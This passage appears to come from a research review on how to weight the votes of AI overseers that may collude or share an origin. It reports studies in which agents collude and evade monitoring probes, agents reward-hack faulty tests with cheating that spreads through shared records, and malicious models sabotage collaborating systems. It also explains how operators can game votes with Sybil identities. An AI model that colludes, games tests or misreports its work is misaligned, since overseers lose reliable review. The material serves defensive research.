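Mohsin and Rahman describe the first detector as an upper bound on how well anyone could detect collusion from the public record. But two detectors that use only public messages did better, so the wording of the messages must contain evidence beyond the positions agents take. Still, the public record often contains little evidence, since in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Agents may also coordinate without leaving a visible trace in their messages.

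Private messages can also suggest collusion that never happens, so a monitor that read only agents' plans would accuse some agents that never acted on them. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, distinguishes agents that plan to collude from those that carry out the plan. It does so partly by measuring regret, which is how far the group's result falls short of the best one available.

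For the probe in the table that caught 45% of attempts, Mohsin and Rahman invited agents to collude and let each one decide. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Because they all received the same invitation, a probe can't separate the two groups by detecting the invitation. This probe is the best available evidence that a model's internal activity reflects the decision itself, but it misses more than half of the attempts and tends to mistake honest agents that coordinate in private for colluders.

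A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high when collusion is rare. Suppose one panel in 1,000 colludes and the system checks 100,000 panels. The free-choice probe would catch 45 of the 100 colluding panels and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The rate can also rise on unfamiliar work. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the stronger probe between committees and code reviews without adjusting it, the false-alarm rate went from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. All of these probes need access to each agent's internal activity, which a public registry or a customer of a closed model doesn't have.

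Collusion is even harder to identify when nobody has asked the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues recreated Cahyono's setting, in which agents can't send complete logs, and counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Their five methods had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on other researchers' episodes of uninstructed collusion, while a simple word classifier scored 0.89 because those agents discussed the arrangement openly. In Rose and colleagues' data, agents mentioned collusion in their stated reasons and reflections in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the agents in the other rounds colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

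## How should votes be counted once overseers are grouped?

A system should usually give each party one vote, and apply a milder discount to overseers who merely share a model. One vote per group removes any benefit from adding identities to a group, but it wastes information from honest overseers and makes grouping mistakes more harmful. Milder discounts waste less information but are easier to attack. No counting rule can stop an operator whose identities the system has placed in enough separate groups.

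### Four ways to weight a group

In the earlier example of nine reviewers, one operator runs the five that approve a change, and four unrelated parties each run one that rejects it. Suppose the system has correctly put the operator's five reviewers in one group. It could weight a group of *m* members in several ways:

- One vote per group, whatever its size.
- A cap, so that members count fully up to a limit, here two votes.
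- A discount for dependence, which gives the group its effective number of votes, here with an error correlation of ρ = 0.5.
- The square root of *m*, a rule that comes from research on public funding.

The last two columns of the table assume that the operator has five identities and can spread them over groups of its own.

| Rule | Operator's five approvals in one group | Four honest rejections in one group | Groups the operator needs to win | Groups needed if two honest reviewers are wrongly merged |
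|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per group | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Cap of two votes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Discount, ρ = 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 4 | 3 |
| Square root | 2.24 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Under one vote per group, the operator loses 4 to 1 if its reviewers are all grouped together, and they must pass as five groups to win 5 to 4. If the system wrongly merges two of the honest reviewers, only three votes oppose the change, so the operator needs only four groups. A cap of two votes per group avoids this loss, because two merged reviewers still have two votes. But it also lets the operator win with three groups, of two, two and one reviewers.

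The rules also differ in what the operator gains from more identities. Under the first two rules, the operator gains nothing by enlarging a group already at its limit. With the discount, a group can approach two votes but never exceed them, so seven identities in three groups can outvote the four honest reviewers. The square-root rule has no ceiling, so seventeen identities in a single group would have 4.12 votes and win without any disguise. That makes it unsafe where identities are nearly free.

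A system can also require approval from a minimum number of groups, in addition to a majority. This helps mainly when few reviewers take part. If only one honest reviewer votes, an operator can win a majority by posing as two groups, but a minimum of three approving groups forces it to pose as three. That minimum also blocks good changes when the reviewers who approve them all belong to one or two groups.

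### Disagreement within a group

The system also needs a rule for when members of the same group disagree. An attacker who can join honest reviewers' groups can exploit this rule.

Suppose the system groups reviewers by model. The operator runs two identities on the same model as one honest reviewer, two on the same model as another, and the fifth on a model no other reviewer uses. If each group casts one vote by majority, the operator outvotes both honest reviewers within their groups, and the change passes 3 to 2. If each group splits its vote in proportion to its members' votes, the change fails 2.67 to 2.33. Grouping by verified owner would prevent this attack, since the operator can't join another owner's group without stealing or renting an identity.

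### Paying clusters instead of names

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study a similar problem in markets for training data. A buyer pays data providers according to how much their data improve a model, and a provider can submit data under several names. Many proposals set the payments by the Shapley value. A provider's Shapley value is the value it adds when it joins the providers who arrived before it, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

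Their example shows how splitting pays:

1. Providers A and B own data that are worth 1 together and nothing apart. Whoever arrives second adds the whole value, so each receives 1/2.
2. A divides its data between two names, A₁ and A₂. The model now needs data from all three names.
3. Whoever arrives last adds the whole value, and each name is last in a third of the orders. Each name therefore receives 1/3.
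4. A collects 2/3 for the same data, and B's payment falls to 1/3.

With *k* names, A would collect *k*/(*k* + 1), which approaches the entire value.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both give every reported name its exact Shapley value and ensure that no provider ever gains by splitting. This holds even if data can only be worth 0 or 1 and adding data never reduces the value. The example is nearly the whole proof, so the theorem rules out exact Shapley payments to names but not every reasonable payment rule.

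For instance, the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every possible set of other providers, assigns A 1/2 both before and after A splits in two. If A splits into three names, its total falls to 3/8. But Banzhaf shares don't generally add up to the full value. After the split in two, they add up to 3/4, and scaling them up to 1 gives A 2/3 again.

Burnat and Davidson's own solution is to pay clusters:

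1. Link pieces of data that seem to have a common origin, using evidence such as identical files, similar content or a recorded source.
2. Treat each connected set of pieces as one cluster.
3. Reduce each cluster to a standard form, for example by keeping one copy of each duplicate.
4. Calculate the Shapley value of each cluster.
5. Divide the cluster's payment among the names that contributed to it.

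A provider provably gains nothing from extra names if its manipulation leaves the clusters and their standard forms unchanged, and if the last step, which divides the payments, preserves the provider's total share. If these conditions hold only partly, how much the provider can gain depends on how much value moves into new clusters, how much the values of the remaining clusters shift, how much the division of payments changes the provider's total share, and how accurately the system estimates the values.

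In the main experiment, eight simulated providers each had 60 examples for a classification task. The table gives the attacker's total payment as a multiple of its honest payment, averaged over 50 runs:

| Attack | Shapley over names | Clusters by similarity | Clusters by recorded source | Clusters by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates under several names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
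| Near-duplicates under several names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Clean split among three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Clustering makes duplication slightly unprofitable. It does not stop a clean split, in which one owner puts different examples under each name, because nothing in the examples links the names. Stopping a clean split requires outside evidence of ownership, such as linked accounts or identity checks.

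Clustering too loosely can be worse than not clustering at all. With a similarity threshold of 0.85, an attacker's gain from a clean split rose to 1.84, because the system merged independent providers and the attacker's extra names took a larger share of the merged clusters. This happens because payment is divided equally within a cluster, so a provider that shares a cluster with one other name receives half the payment under one name and three quarters under three. With near-duplicates and a 40% rate of false merges, equal division produced a gain of 2.46. Dividing by the number of distinct examples cut the effect of false merges by more than half. False splits did less damage, with a gain of at most 1.13.

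The right threshold also depends on the material. For CIFAR-10 images, thresholds of 0.90 and above stopped the near-duplicate attack. For news text, 0.85 and 0.90 worked, but 0.95 missed the near-duplicates because their similarity was only about 0.92. Burnat and Davidson could partly predict the safe range. For another image collection, they predicted that thresholds from 0.78 upwards would work, and the gain was 1.70 at 0.75 and almost exactly 1 from 0.80 upwards.

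The reasoning behind these results applies to votes, but the numbers don't. A rule that counts names rewards an operator for splitting into several, and clustering by content catches only an operator that submits copies. Five reviewers with the same owner that use different models and write different reviews resemble a clean split, so only evidence of ownership can group them. The gain of 1.61 depends on how much each portion of the data improves a model, which has no equivalent in a vote. Splitting can also raise a payment without adding power. For example, if a decision needs everyone's consent, A can block it just as well under one name as under two.

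### Discounting copies by degree

A group has a boundary, and an attacker can place identities just outside it. Berriaud and colleagues avoid a fixed boundary by giving each item a weight that depends on its distance from the others. They designed their method for posts in a news feed and require the weights to have these properties:

- **Positivity:** every item has some weight.
- **Symmetry:** items in interchangeable positions have equal weight.
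- **Clone fairness:** items that are close together have similar weights.
- **Continuity:** a small change in the items changes the weights only slightly.
- **Locality:** adding near-copies of an item hardly affects the weights of items farther away than a chosen distance.

In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a distance α beyond which items count as unrelated.
2. For a threshold *r* between 0 and α, link all items that are no more than *r* apart.
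3. Put items with exactly the same links, counting each item as linked to itself, into one class.
4. Give every class the same total weight and divide it equally among the members.
5. Average the resulting weights over all values of *r* from 0 to α.

Suppose the operator's five reviewers are all 0.1α apart, and the four honest reviewers are more than α from everyone. At thresholds below 0.1α, each of the nine is its own class, and the operator has 5/9 of the weight. At thresholds from 0.1α to α, its reviewers form one of five classes and have 1/5 of the weight. Its average share is 0.1 × 5/9 + 0.9 × 1/5, or 24%. However many copies it added at the same spacing, its average share would not exceed 28%.

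Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit that doesn't depend on the number of copies. If an attacker adds copies within distance ρ of one of *n* original items, the attacker's total share is at most

*W* + 2*n*²ρ/α

where *W* is the share that items near the target (including the target itself) had before the attack. This guarantee is often too weak to be useful. With five original items and ρ = 0.1α, the second term is 5, although no share can exceed 1. In the researchers' own illustration, with 26 posts and ρ = 0.05α, it is nearly 68.

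In the illustration, an attacker who added 20 variants of a post captured close to half of an equally weighted feed, but only about as much of the reweighted feed as a few independent posts would have. In simulations with random feeds, the attacker's share levelled off as the number of copies grew, but at a higher level when the copies were less alike, so an attacker gains by varying them.

The method also reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is unavoidable if the distance measure can't distinguish coordinated agreement from genuine agreement. The method's success therefore depends on the measure. For overseers, it could combine ownership, model lineage and past errors, but the wording of their reports would be a poor choice because it is a poor guide to the overseers' ancestry.

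### Support from people who are not connected

A system can also reward support that comes from several groups at once, instead of weighting each group separately. Economists developed this idea for quadratic funding, a way to divide subsidies among public projects. A project with donations *c*₁, *c*₂, … receives (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)² in total, though in practice organisers scale the subsidies to fit a fixed budget. Without scaling, one donor who gives $5 attracts no subsidy, while five donors who give $1 each attract $20. A donor can therefore attract $20 by splitting $5 among five false names.

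Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) summarise their earlier paper on this problem in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*. They note that the quadratic funding formula is optimal only if donors act alone and in their own interest, so ordinary friends who support each other's projects also distort its results. They tested several proposed rules that discount support from connected donors. Pairwise Discounting and Cluster Match failed the test for resistance to collusion. Under Offset Match, a donation could fail to increase the project's funding at all. Their own design, Connection-Oriented Cluster Match, passed several versions of the collusion test.

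*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes a rule the researchers introduced at Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. Their first design took an extra square root of a donation whenever the donor had a connection to the other group in a comparison. Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that the extra root applied to nearly every donation, and good and bad projects received almost equal subsidies. The researchers replaced the design with a simpler one that lacked its mathematical guarantee.

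For every pair of groups, the simpler rule totals the donations from people who belong only to the first group and those from people who belong only to the second, multiplies the two totals and takes the square root. The subsidy is twice the sum of these square roots. Five donors who give $1 each attract no subsidy if they all belong to one group, $4.90 if they form groups of three and two, and the full $20 if each is in a separate group.

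Miller and colleagues extend the rule to voting by taking the square root of a project's total funding. If the groups don't overlap and each reviewer spends one voting credit, a group of *m* reviewers has √*m* votes, as in the earlier table. The rule thus removes the subsidy for support from a single group, but that group can still win a vote by adding reviewers.

Thirty-two of the 38 funding rounds held after the new rule was introduced used it or a mixture of the old and new rules. Together they distributed about $4 million. The researchers interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds, and all eight considered the new rule better at distributing money. One of them objected that it penalises donors who have followed the same projects for years and independently reached the same conclusion. The interviews show that the rule was popular with these volunteers, but they do not measure how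 well it resists Sybils. One of the researchers worked part-time at Gitcoin during part of the project.

How well the rule works depends on how well the groups are chosen. Gitcoin first considered grouping donors by public records of event attendance and membership, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then tried grouping donors who had supported exactly the same set of projects. Colluders could evade this by giving most of their money to one project and small amounts to different combinations of others. With ten projects, there are 512 combinations, so hundreds of colluders could each appear to belong to a different group. The final version puts a donor in one group for each project they supported, with more weight in the groups for projects they gave more to.

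### Known copies, related sources and missing votes

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compares weighting rules on real data. It combines scores from 148 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into one ranking of 354 model configurations. The benchmarks correspond to overseers, and related benchmarks can dominate the ranking just as related overseers can dominate a vote.

To test this, Lin and Lin added four exact copies of a benchmark and measured how far the models moved in the ranking. They repeated this for eight benchmarks:

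| Weighting rule | Average movement in places |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.95 |
| Equal weight for each group of similar descriptions | 0.88 |
| Continuous discount for similar descriptions | 0.63 |
| Known copies share one weight | 0.15 |

Knowing which benchmarks were copies worked much better than inferring it from their descriptions. The remaining movement came from the starting point of the calculation and disappeared when Lin and Lin used the shared weights from the start.

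They also weighted benchmarks by source family, a set of benchmarks that share questions or derive from one another, and tested how well the combined ranking predicted rankings on benchmarks they had left out. On the stricter of two samples, the correlation was 0.852 with source-family weights, 0.840 with equal weights and 0.839 with the continuous discount. On the broader sample, the correlations were 0.806, 0.799 and 0.802, in the same order. These differences are small, and because this test measures something different from the test of known-copy weights, the results don't show which of those two weightings is better.

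Unlike a copy, a related benchmark may contain new questions, so the two should be treated differently. In a simulation where each ability had a fixed total weight, adding copies left the error in the estimates unchanged, but adding independent measurements reduced it. A panel should likewise keep related overseers who examine the work separately and limit their combined weight, instead of discarding all but one.

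Missing votes can make a discount counterproductive. Suppose five related overseers share one vote, so each has a fixed weight of 0.2. If only one of them reviews a change, the group contributes 0.2 of a vote instead of a full one. Lin and Lin found this effect when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on its copies. The continuous discount then moved models by 0.76 places on average, compared with 0.68 for equal weights. Recalculating the weights for each model from the benchmarks it had scores on reduced the movement to 0.15. A review system should therefore divide a group's weight among only the members who voted on the item.

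### Medians and other robust averages

When overseers give scores, a few extreme ones can distort the average. Suppose the operator's five reviewers score a change 10 out of 10 and the four honest reviewers score it 2. The average is 6.4. The median is worse, at 10, because the operator controls the middle score. If the system first reduces the operator's reviewers to one score, the average falls to 3.6 and the median to 2. A median protects only against a dishonest minority, so the system has to group Sybils before taking it. For yes-or-no votes, the median adds nothing because it is the same as the majority.

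*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies this idea to language models that score an answer on several qualities, such as correctness and clarity. It uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores. Taking the median of each quality separately can miss a strange combination of scores. If the right scores are 2.5 and 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 5, a judge that gives 0 and 5 is far from the truth, although each score is within the normal range. To find the geometric median, the method starts from the average, reduces the weight of judges far from it, and repeats until the result settles.

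With three judges, the geometric median limits the damage one faulty judge can do, but two faulty judges can move it anywhere. Acharya and colleagues tested it on human ratings of AI answers by replacing 30% of the judges' score sets with random combinations of the lowest and highest scores. One panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and 1.45 with an ordinary average. When all the scores were genuine, the geometric median increased the panels' error by at most 6.4%, and usually by about 1%.

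This is good evidence about random failures, which do occur. One small judge failed to produce readable scores on 33% of the items in one dataset, and the software recorded zeros instead. It is weaker evidence about Sybils, because the researchers corrupted each judge's scores independently. At a 30% corruption rate, at least two of three judges are corrupted on only about 22% of items, whereas an operator that controls two judges can corrupt both every time. The judges' scores also had average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71, so even honest judges may make the same mistakes, and a median doesn't correct a mistake that most of the panel makes.

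The geometric median had the greatest advantage over the ordinary average when scores were far outside the scale, with an error of 9.2 compared with about 4,951 for the average. A system can prevent such large errors by rejecting scores outside the scale. ERC-8004 accepts them, so using a median there would keep a single rating from ruining a well-reviewed agent's record.

A system could also exclude suspicious models altogether. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added malicious models to systems of collaborating models, which lowered performance by 7.12% on reasoning tasks and 7.94% on safety tasks. Outside supervisors that identified and disabled suspected models brought performance back to 95.31% of its original level on average. If these percentages are comparable, performance without any defence was about 92–93% of the original level, so exclusion recovered less than half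 of the loss.

### Honest overseers who share a provider

Many honest overseers will use models from the same few companies, so a rule that treats a shared provider like a shared controller penalises them heavily. Suppose all four honest reviewers in the example use one company's model, and the system puts them in one group. Their rejections only tie with the operator's approvals under one vote per group or the cap of two. The rejections lose 1.60 to 1.67 under the discount and 2 to 2.24 under the square root.

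The other rules also have drawbacks. If approval requires three groups, the four reviewers can't approve a good change by themselves. If their group gives a score of 2 and the operator's gives 10, the median is 6, although it would be 2 if the four counted separately. Clone-robust weighting reduces the honest reviewers' influence less if the distance measure places them farther apart than the operator's reviewers. At a spacing of 0.5α, their combined share falls from 76% to 61%, which is still a majority.

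A shared provider is too weak a sign of shared errors to justify these penalties. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within companies than between them. At those correlations, four judges from one company provide 1.74 effective votes and four from different companies provide 1.85, whereas one vote per provider would count the first group as 1 vote and the second as 4.

Overseers with the same controller should share one vote, so the system should first merge votes by controller and then discount the remaining votes by the correlation it has measured between their models. In the example, the operator would have one vote and the four honest reviewers would together have 1.74, so the change would fail.

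One vote per provider is also easy to exploit. An operator could run its five reviewers on models from five companies and get five votes, while hundreds of honest reviewers who use one popular model would share a single vote.

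## What does provenance fail to show?

Accurate records of origin show who runs each overseer, which model it uses and what it read. They don't show whether some unrecorded cause makes overseers wrong together, whether overseers have influenced one another while working, or how much separate evidence related overseers hold. Once overseers get more votes for being independent, parties also have a reason to falsify the records. Researchers have sketched ways to prove separate origins in private, but getting parties to report their origins honestly is still an open problem.

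### Causes that no record lists

Two reports that share no recorded source may still not be independent. Bara's examples are two datasets that sample the same population, two sensors that suffer the same interference, and two documents that both depend on an unrecorded third.

Suppose two reviewers read test logs from two laboratories, and each log is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both logs are wrong 1% of the time. But if both laboratories use the same testing library, and a fault in it causes half of each log's errors, always in both logs at once, then both logs are wrong about 5.3% of the time. The system still counts two evidence roots, because the records correctly list two logs.

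Competing AI companies also share suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places data companies such as Scale AI and Mercor upstream of the model developers. Two models may therefore have learned from the same hired annotators even though a comparison of their weights would find no relation. Cen and colleagues built a network of about 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 public documents, which leave out private deals.

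Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that similar data, architectures and training techniques can give models from different makers the same blind spots. That could explain why the errors in Kohli's panel were almost as correlated between companies as within them. *Scaling Sameness* also recommends treating unanimity on ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign. This is sensible because independent reviewers should sometimes disagree about such cases, but unanimity alone can't show whether the reviewers share a flaw or are right.

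A system can detect a hidden cause of shared errors without identifying it, by measuring how often overseers are wrong together on items with known answers. This works only if the cause affected those items. If a shared testing library became faulty last week, last year's error data will not reveal the fault.

### One operator, several model families

Different models don't imply different parties, because one party can use several models. In a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, 81% of enterprises had three or more model families in testing or production. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 59% of the deployed agents in its survey coordinate several models.

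Companies seem to add providers instead of switching between them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. Adding a model family takes little effort, because services such as OpenRouter offer models from dozens of developers through one interface.

It is therefore ordinary for an operator to run its reviewers on three model families. A set of reviews from three families is almost as likely to come from one operator as from three, so a system can't substitute model diversity for records of ownership.

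### Dependence that arises during the work

Overseers that start out independent can become dependent when they see one another's work. The most direct evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. The agents wrote programs rather than judging them, but they worked from a shared record like the one a review panel might have.

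Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. Under the rules, agents could not write code specifically to pass the tests, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams of four or 16, where each agent could see its teammates' earlier submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

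This comparison may exaggerate the effect. If some problems are easier to cheat on, cheats will appear both in the record and among the agents that read it, even without any influence. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the record:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

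The 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because agents in teams were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, that statement by itself led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. A single accepted cheat still had a large effect on all three models.

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

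Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

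The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to reviewers. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may simply show agents a method that works. If it acts as permission, reviewers should also become more lenient when they see that the system has accepted bad work. If it mainly supplies a method, the effect on reviewers may be weaker, because approving bad work requires no technique. Both explanations may be true. The results from the 30 lone agents support the first, since nobody had shown them a method, while the copying of rejected cheats supports the second.

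Outside the laboratory, influence is harder to separate from selection. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that seems to have spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. The foundation cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. The board may therefore have brought together agents already inclined to cheat, as well as leading others to do so.

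### Groups fixed in advance

A system that groups overseers before the work begins will miss this kind of dependence. Suppose nine reviewers have different owners, models and evidence, and each approves 7% of bad changes when working alone. If their errors were independent, a majority would approve about one in 6,000 bad changes.

Suppose that in one case out of ten, all nine reviewers first see a similar bad change marked as accepted, and each then approves with probability 94%. Across all cases, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and the correlation between two reviewers' errors is 0.51, so the nine reviewers have only 1.8 effective votes. The example uses Vaid's rates for programmers, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how a real panel would behave.

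The records could capture this dependence if they were specific to each decision. A derivation graph can include the verdicts and past cases that each reviewer saw, so the system can group reviewers by what they saw for that decision. It is simpler to collect every verdict before showing any reviewer the others. Starting each review in a new conversation should also help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%.

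Isolation also blocks good influence. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater's code. That number fell to 12 with a warning from an honest agent in the team chat, and to 2 with two warnings. Timing also matters, since in another experiment 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat was already recorded as accepted. A panel could get some of the benefits of both isolation and discussion by collecting sealed verdicts before discussion and counting only those as independent.

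### One model, separate evidence

A shared origin is also weak evidence of shared control. Thousands of unrelated customers use the same popular model, and each may give it information that nobody else has. Merging the model's instances into one vote discards that information.

A system can lose a lot of accuracy if it keeps only one report from each model. In Bara's data, one small model read 16 separate memos about a company, and the combined estimate of revenue had a typical error of 23.5, where true revenues varied around 500. By Bara's formulas, keeping only one of the 16 reports would raise the typical error to about 66.

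The model's estimates in the 16 reports were too low by 11.3 on average, and averaging the reports can't remove an error they all share. But correcting for this error barely changed the results, so the model's other mistakes must have largely cancelled out across memos. By contrast, the model tended to repeat its mistake when it reread the same memo.

Sharing a model matters most when overseers also read the same material, as Kohli's judges did. A system should record both the model and the material, and apply the largest discount to overseers that share both. Overseers that share a model can still make the same mistake on different material, because a model that misunderstands a common phrase will do so in every document that contains it.

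### Few providers, few groups

If a system gives each model provider one vote, the number of votes depends on how concentrated the market is. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that its reciprocal is the number of equal-sized firms that would be equally concentrated:

equal providers = 1 / Σ*s*ᵢ²

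where *s*ᵢ is the share of provider *i*. The sum is also the probability that two users share a provider, if one draws them at random in proportion to the shares.

Estimates of the shares differ widely. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, covers enterprise spending on model access in its report *2026* (2026). Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports a survey of 162 enterprises. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) studies the market for running models, and Akimitsu measures how much people use each provider's models.

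| Source | Measure | Largest shares | Chance of a shared provider | Equal providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprise spending | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 41% | 2.5 |
| Marshall | Main agent platform | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | 18–21% | 4.7–5.6 |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | Market share, early 2026 | OpenAI 34%; top four 81% | 21% | 4.8 |
| Akimitsu | Model usage | About a dozen providers | 12% | 8.7 |

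Marshall's survey gives a range because the shares of the smaller platforms are unknown. The sources disagree partly because some measure spending and others measure use. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that models with published weights processed 78% of the tokens on its service in late November, while closed models accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending. None of these sources gives the number of overseers, which a voting system needs.

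In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 leading finished agent products and found that almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models at the end of 2025. Nine of the 30 explicitly let users choose between providers.

Suppose 100 honest overseers use providers in the proportions that Menlo Ventures reports. Fifty-five use Anthropic's models, 31 use OpenAI's, nine use Google's, and five use others. With one vote per provider, the 40 overseers on OpenAI and Google models outvote the 55 on Anthropic models by two to one. Another 10,000 overseers using the same three providers would add no votes.

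The provider is still worth recording because overseers that share one can fail together. Staufer and colleagues warn that a shared provider is a single point of failure, since an outage or a decline in a model's safety affects every agent that depends on it. If a provider updates its model, all the overseers that use it may get worse on the same day. A system could retest those overseers after each update instead of permanently reducing their votes.

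### The incentive to hide ancestry

These limits apply even when every record is accurate, and a rule that rewards independence also gives parties a reason to falsify the records. Bara points out that an agent gains influence by concealing its sources, and that a coalition gains influence by making one source look like several.

Suppose a party gains *G* by hiding a link between two of its overseers, loses *L* if the system discovers the link, and faces a probability *d* of discovery. Hiding the link pays if

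(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*

The better tests of model outputs discover roughly 85% of hidden links. At that rate, a penalty equal to 18% of what a party gains by hiding links is enough to deter it. But a party that can abandon a discredited identity and register another loses almost nothing, so it still benefits from hiding links. In a large pool, even good tests of ancestry will falsely link some honest overseers, so a heavy penalty would also fall on them.

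Parties can also gain from claiming links that don't exist. If one side's declaration is enough, a dishonest overseer can reduce honest rivals' combined weight by declaring itself related to them. If both sides must confirm a link, related overseers can hide it by staying silent. Declarations need outside evidence in either case.

Mechanisms that reward truthful content don't solve this problem. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a source eventually does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by any other strategy. But a true report can still be a copy, and peer prediction even rewards copying.

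In other settings, the threat of checking is enough to keep people honest. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes a mechanism in which agents report their own competence. The mechanism compares the number of agents claiming each level with the true number and checks agents at any level that too many claim. In its only equilibrium, every agent tells the truth and the mechanism checks none of them.

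Ancestry lacks the features that make this work. Nobody knows in advance how many independent groups a set of overseers should contain, so one false claim of independence doesn't produce a noticeable surplus of groups. A test can settle whether an overseer is competent, but a test of ancestry can miss a real link, and no test can rule out a source that nobody recorded.

How much of this a system can control depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents under rules that several organisations agreed on, and agents on the open internet. A company that runs its whole panel can record which documents it delivers to each reviewer, so it doesn't have to rely on their declarations. A group of companies can agree to audits, but each may still want to protect its sources. On the open internet, no common authority can require such records or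 audits, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure.

### Proving separate origins in private

Some honest parties have good reasons not to disclose their sources. Bara gives the example of a journalist who wants to show that two reports come from different people without identifying either. Companies may likewise want to show, without revealing private documents, that their evidence doesn't overlap.

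Bara suggests that cryptography could help, but doesn't build a system. One could work as follows:

1. Each reviewer lists the hashes of its sources and publishes a commitment to the list, a sealed version that others can't read and the reviewer can't later change.
2. Two reviewers run a joint calculation that reveals only whether their lists have an entry in common.
3. They prove that the calculation used the lists they committed to.
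4. If the lists don't overlap, the system treats the evidence as separate.

The reviewers have to do the calculation together because neither knows the other's list. In an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, one prover knows the whole secret. A trusted intermediary that delivered the documents to both reviewers could instead make the proof alone, but it would know all their sources.

Researchers have proposed related tools. *ZKPROV* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the datasets behind a language model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains how a company can prove that a hidden model meets a standard, such as accuracy or fairness, on a given test set. Both papers deal with claims about material the prover has. A claim of separate origin is harder to prove because it also covers material the prover says it never used.

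A proof about two lists can't show that either list is complete, because it remains mathematically valid even if a reviewer leaves out a source. Altered copies of one document would also pass as separate sources. Bara notes that parties can manufacture sources unless something limits their creation, such as trusted hardware or an authenticating institution. A proof that sources are separate also can't rule out a hidden common cause, so the two laboratories with the same faulty library would pass.

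The answers can leak information too. Someone who wants to know whether a journalist spoke to a particular person could submit a list containing only that person and see whether the lists overlap. The system could limit the number of comparisons, or reveal only whether the overlap exceeds a threshold, but either measure makes the check less precise.

### Overseers without proof

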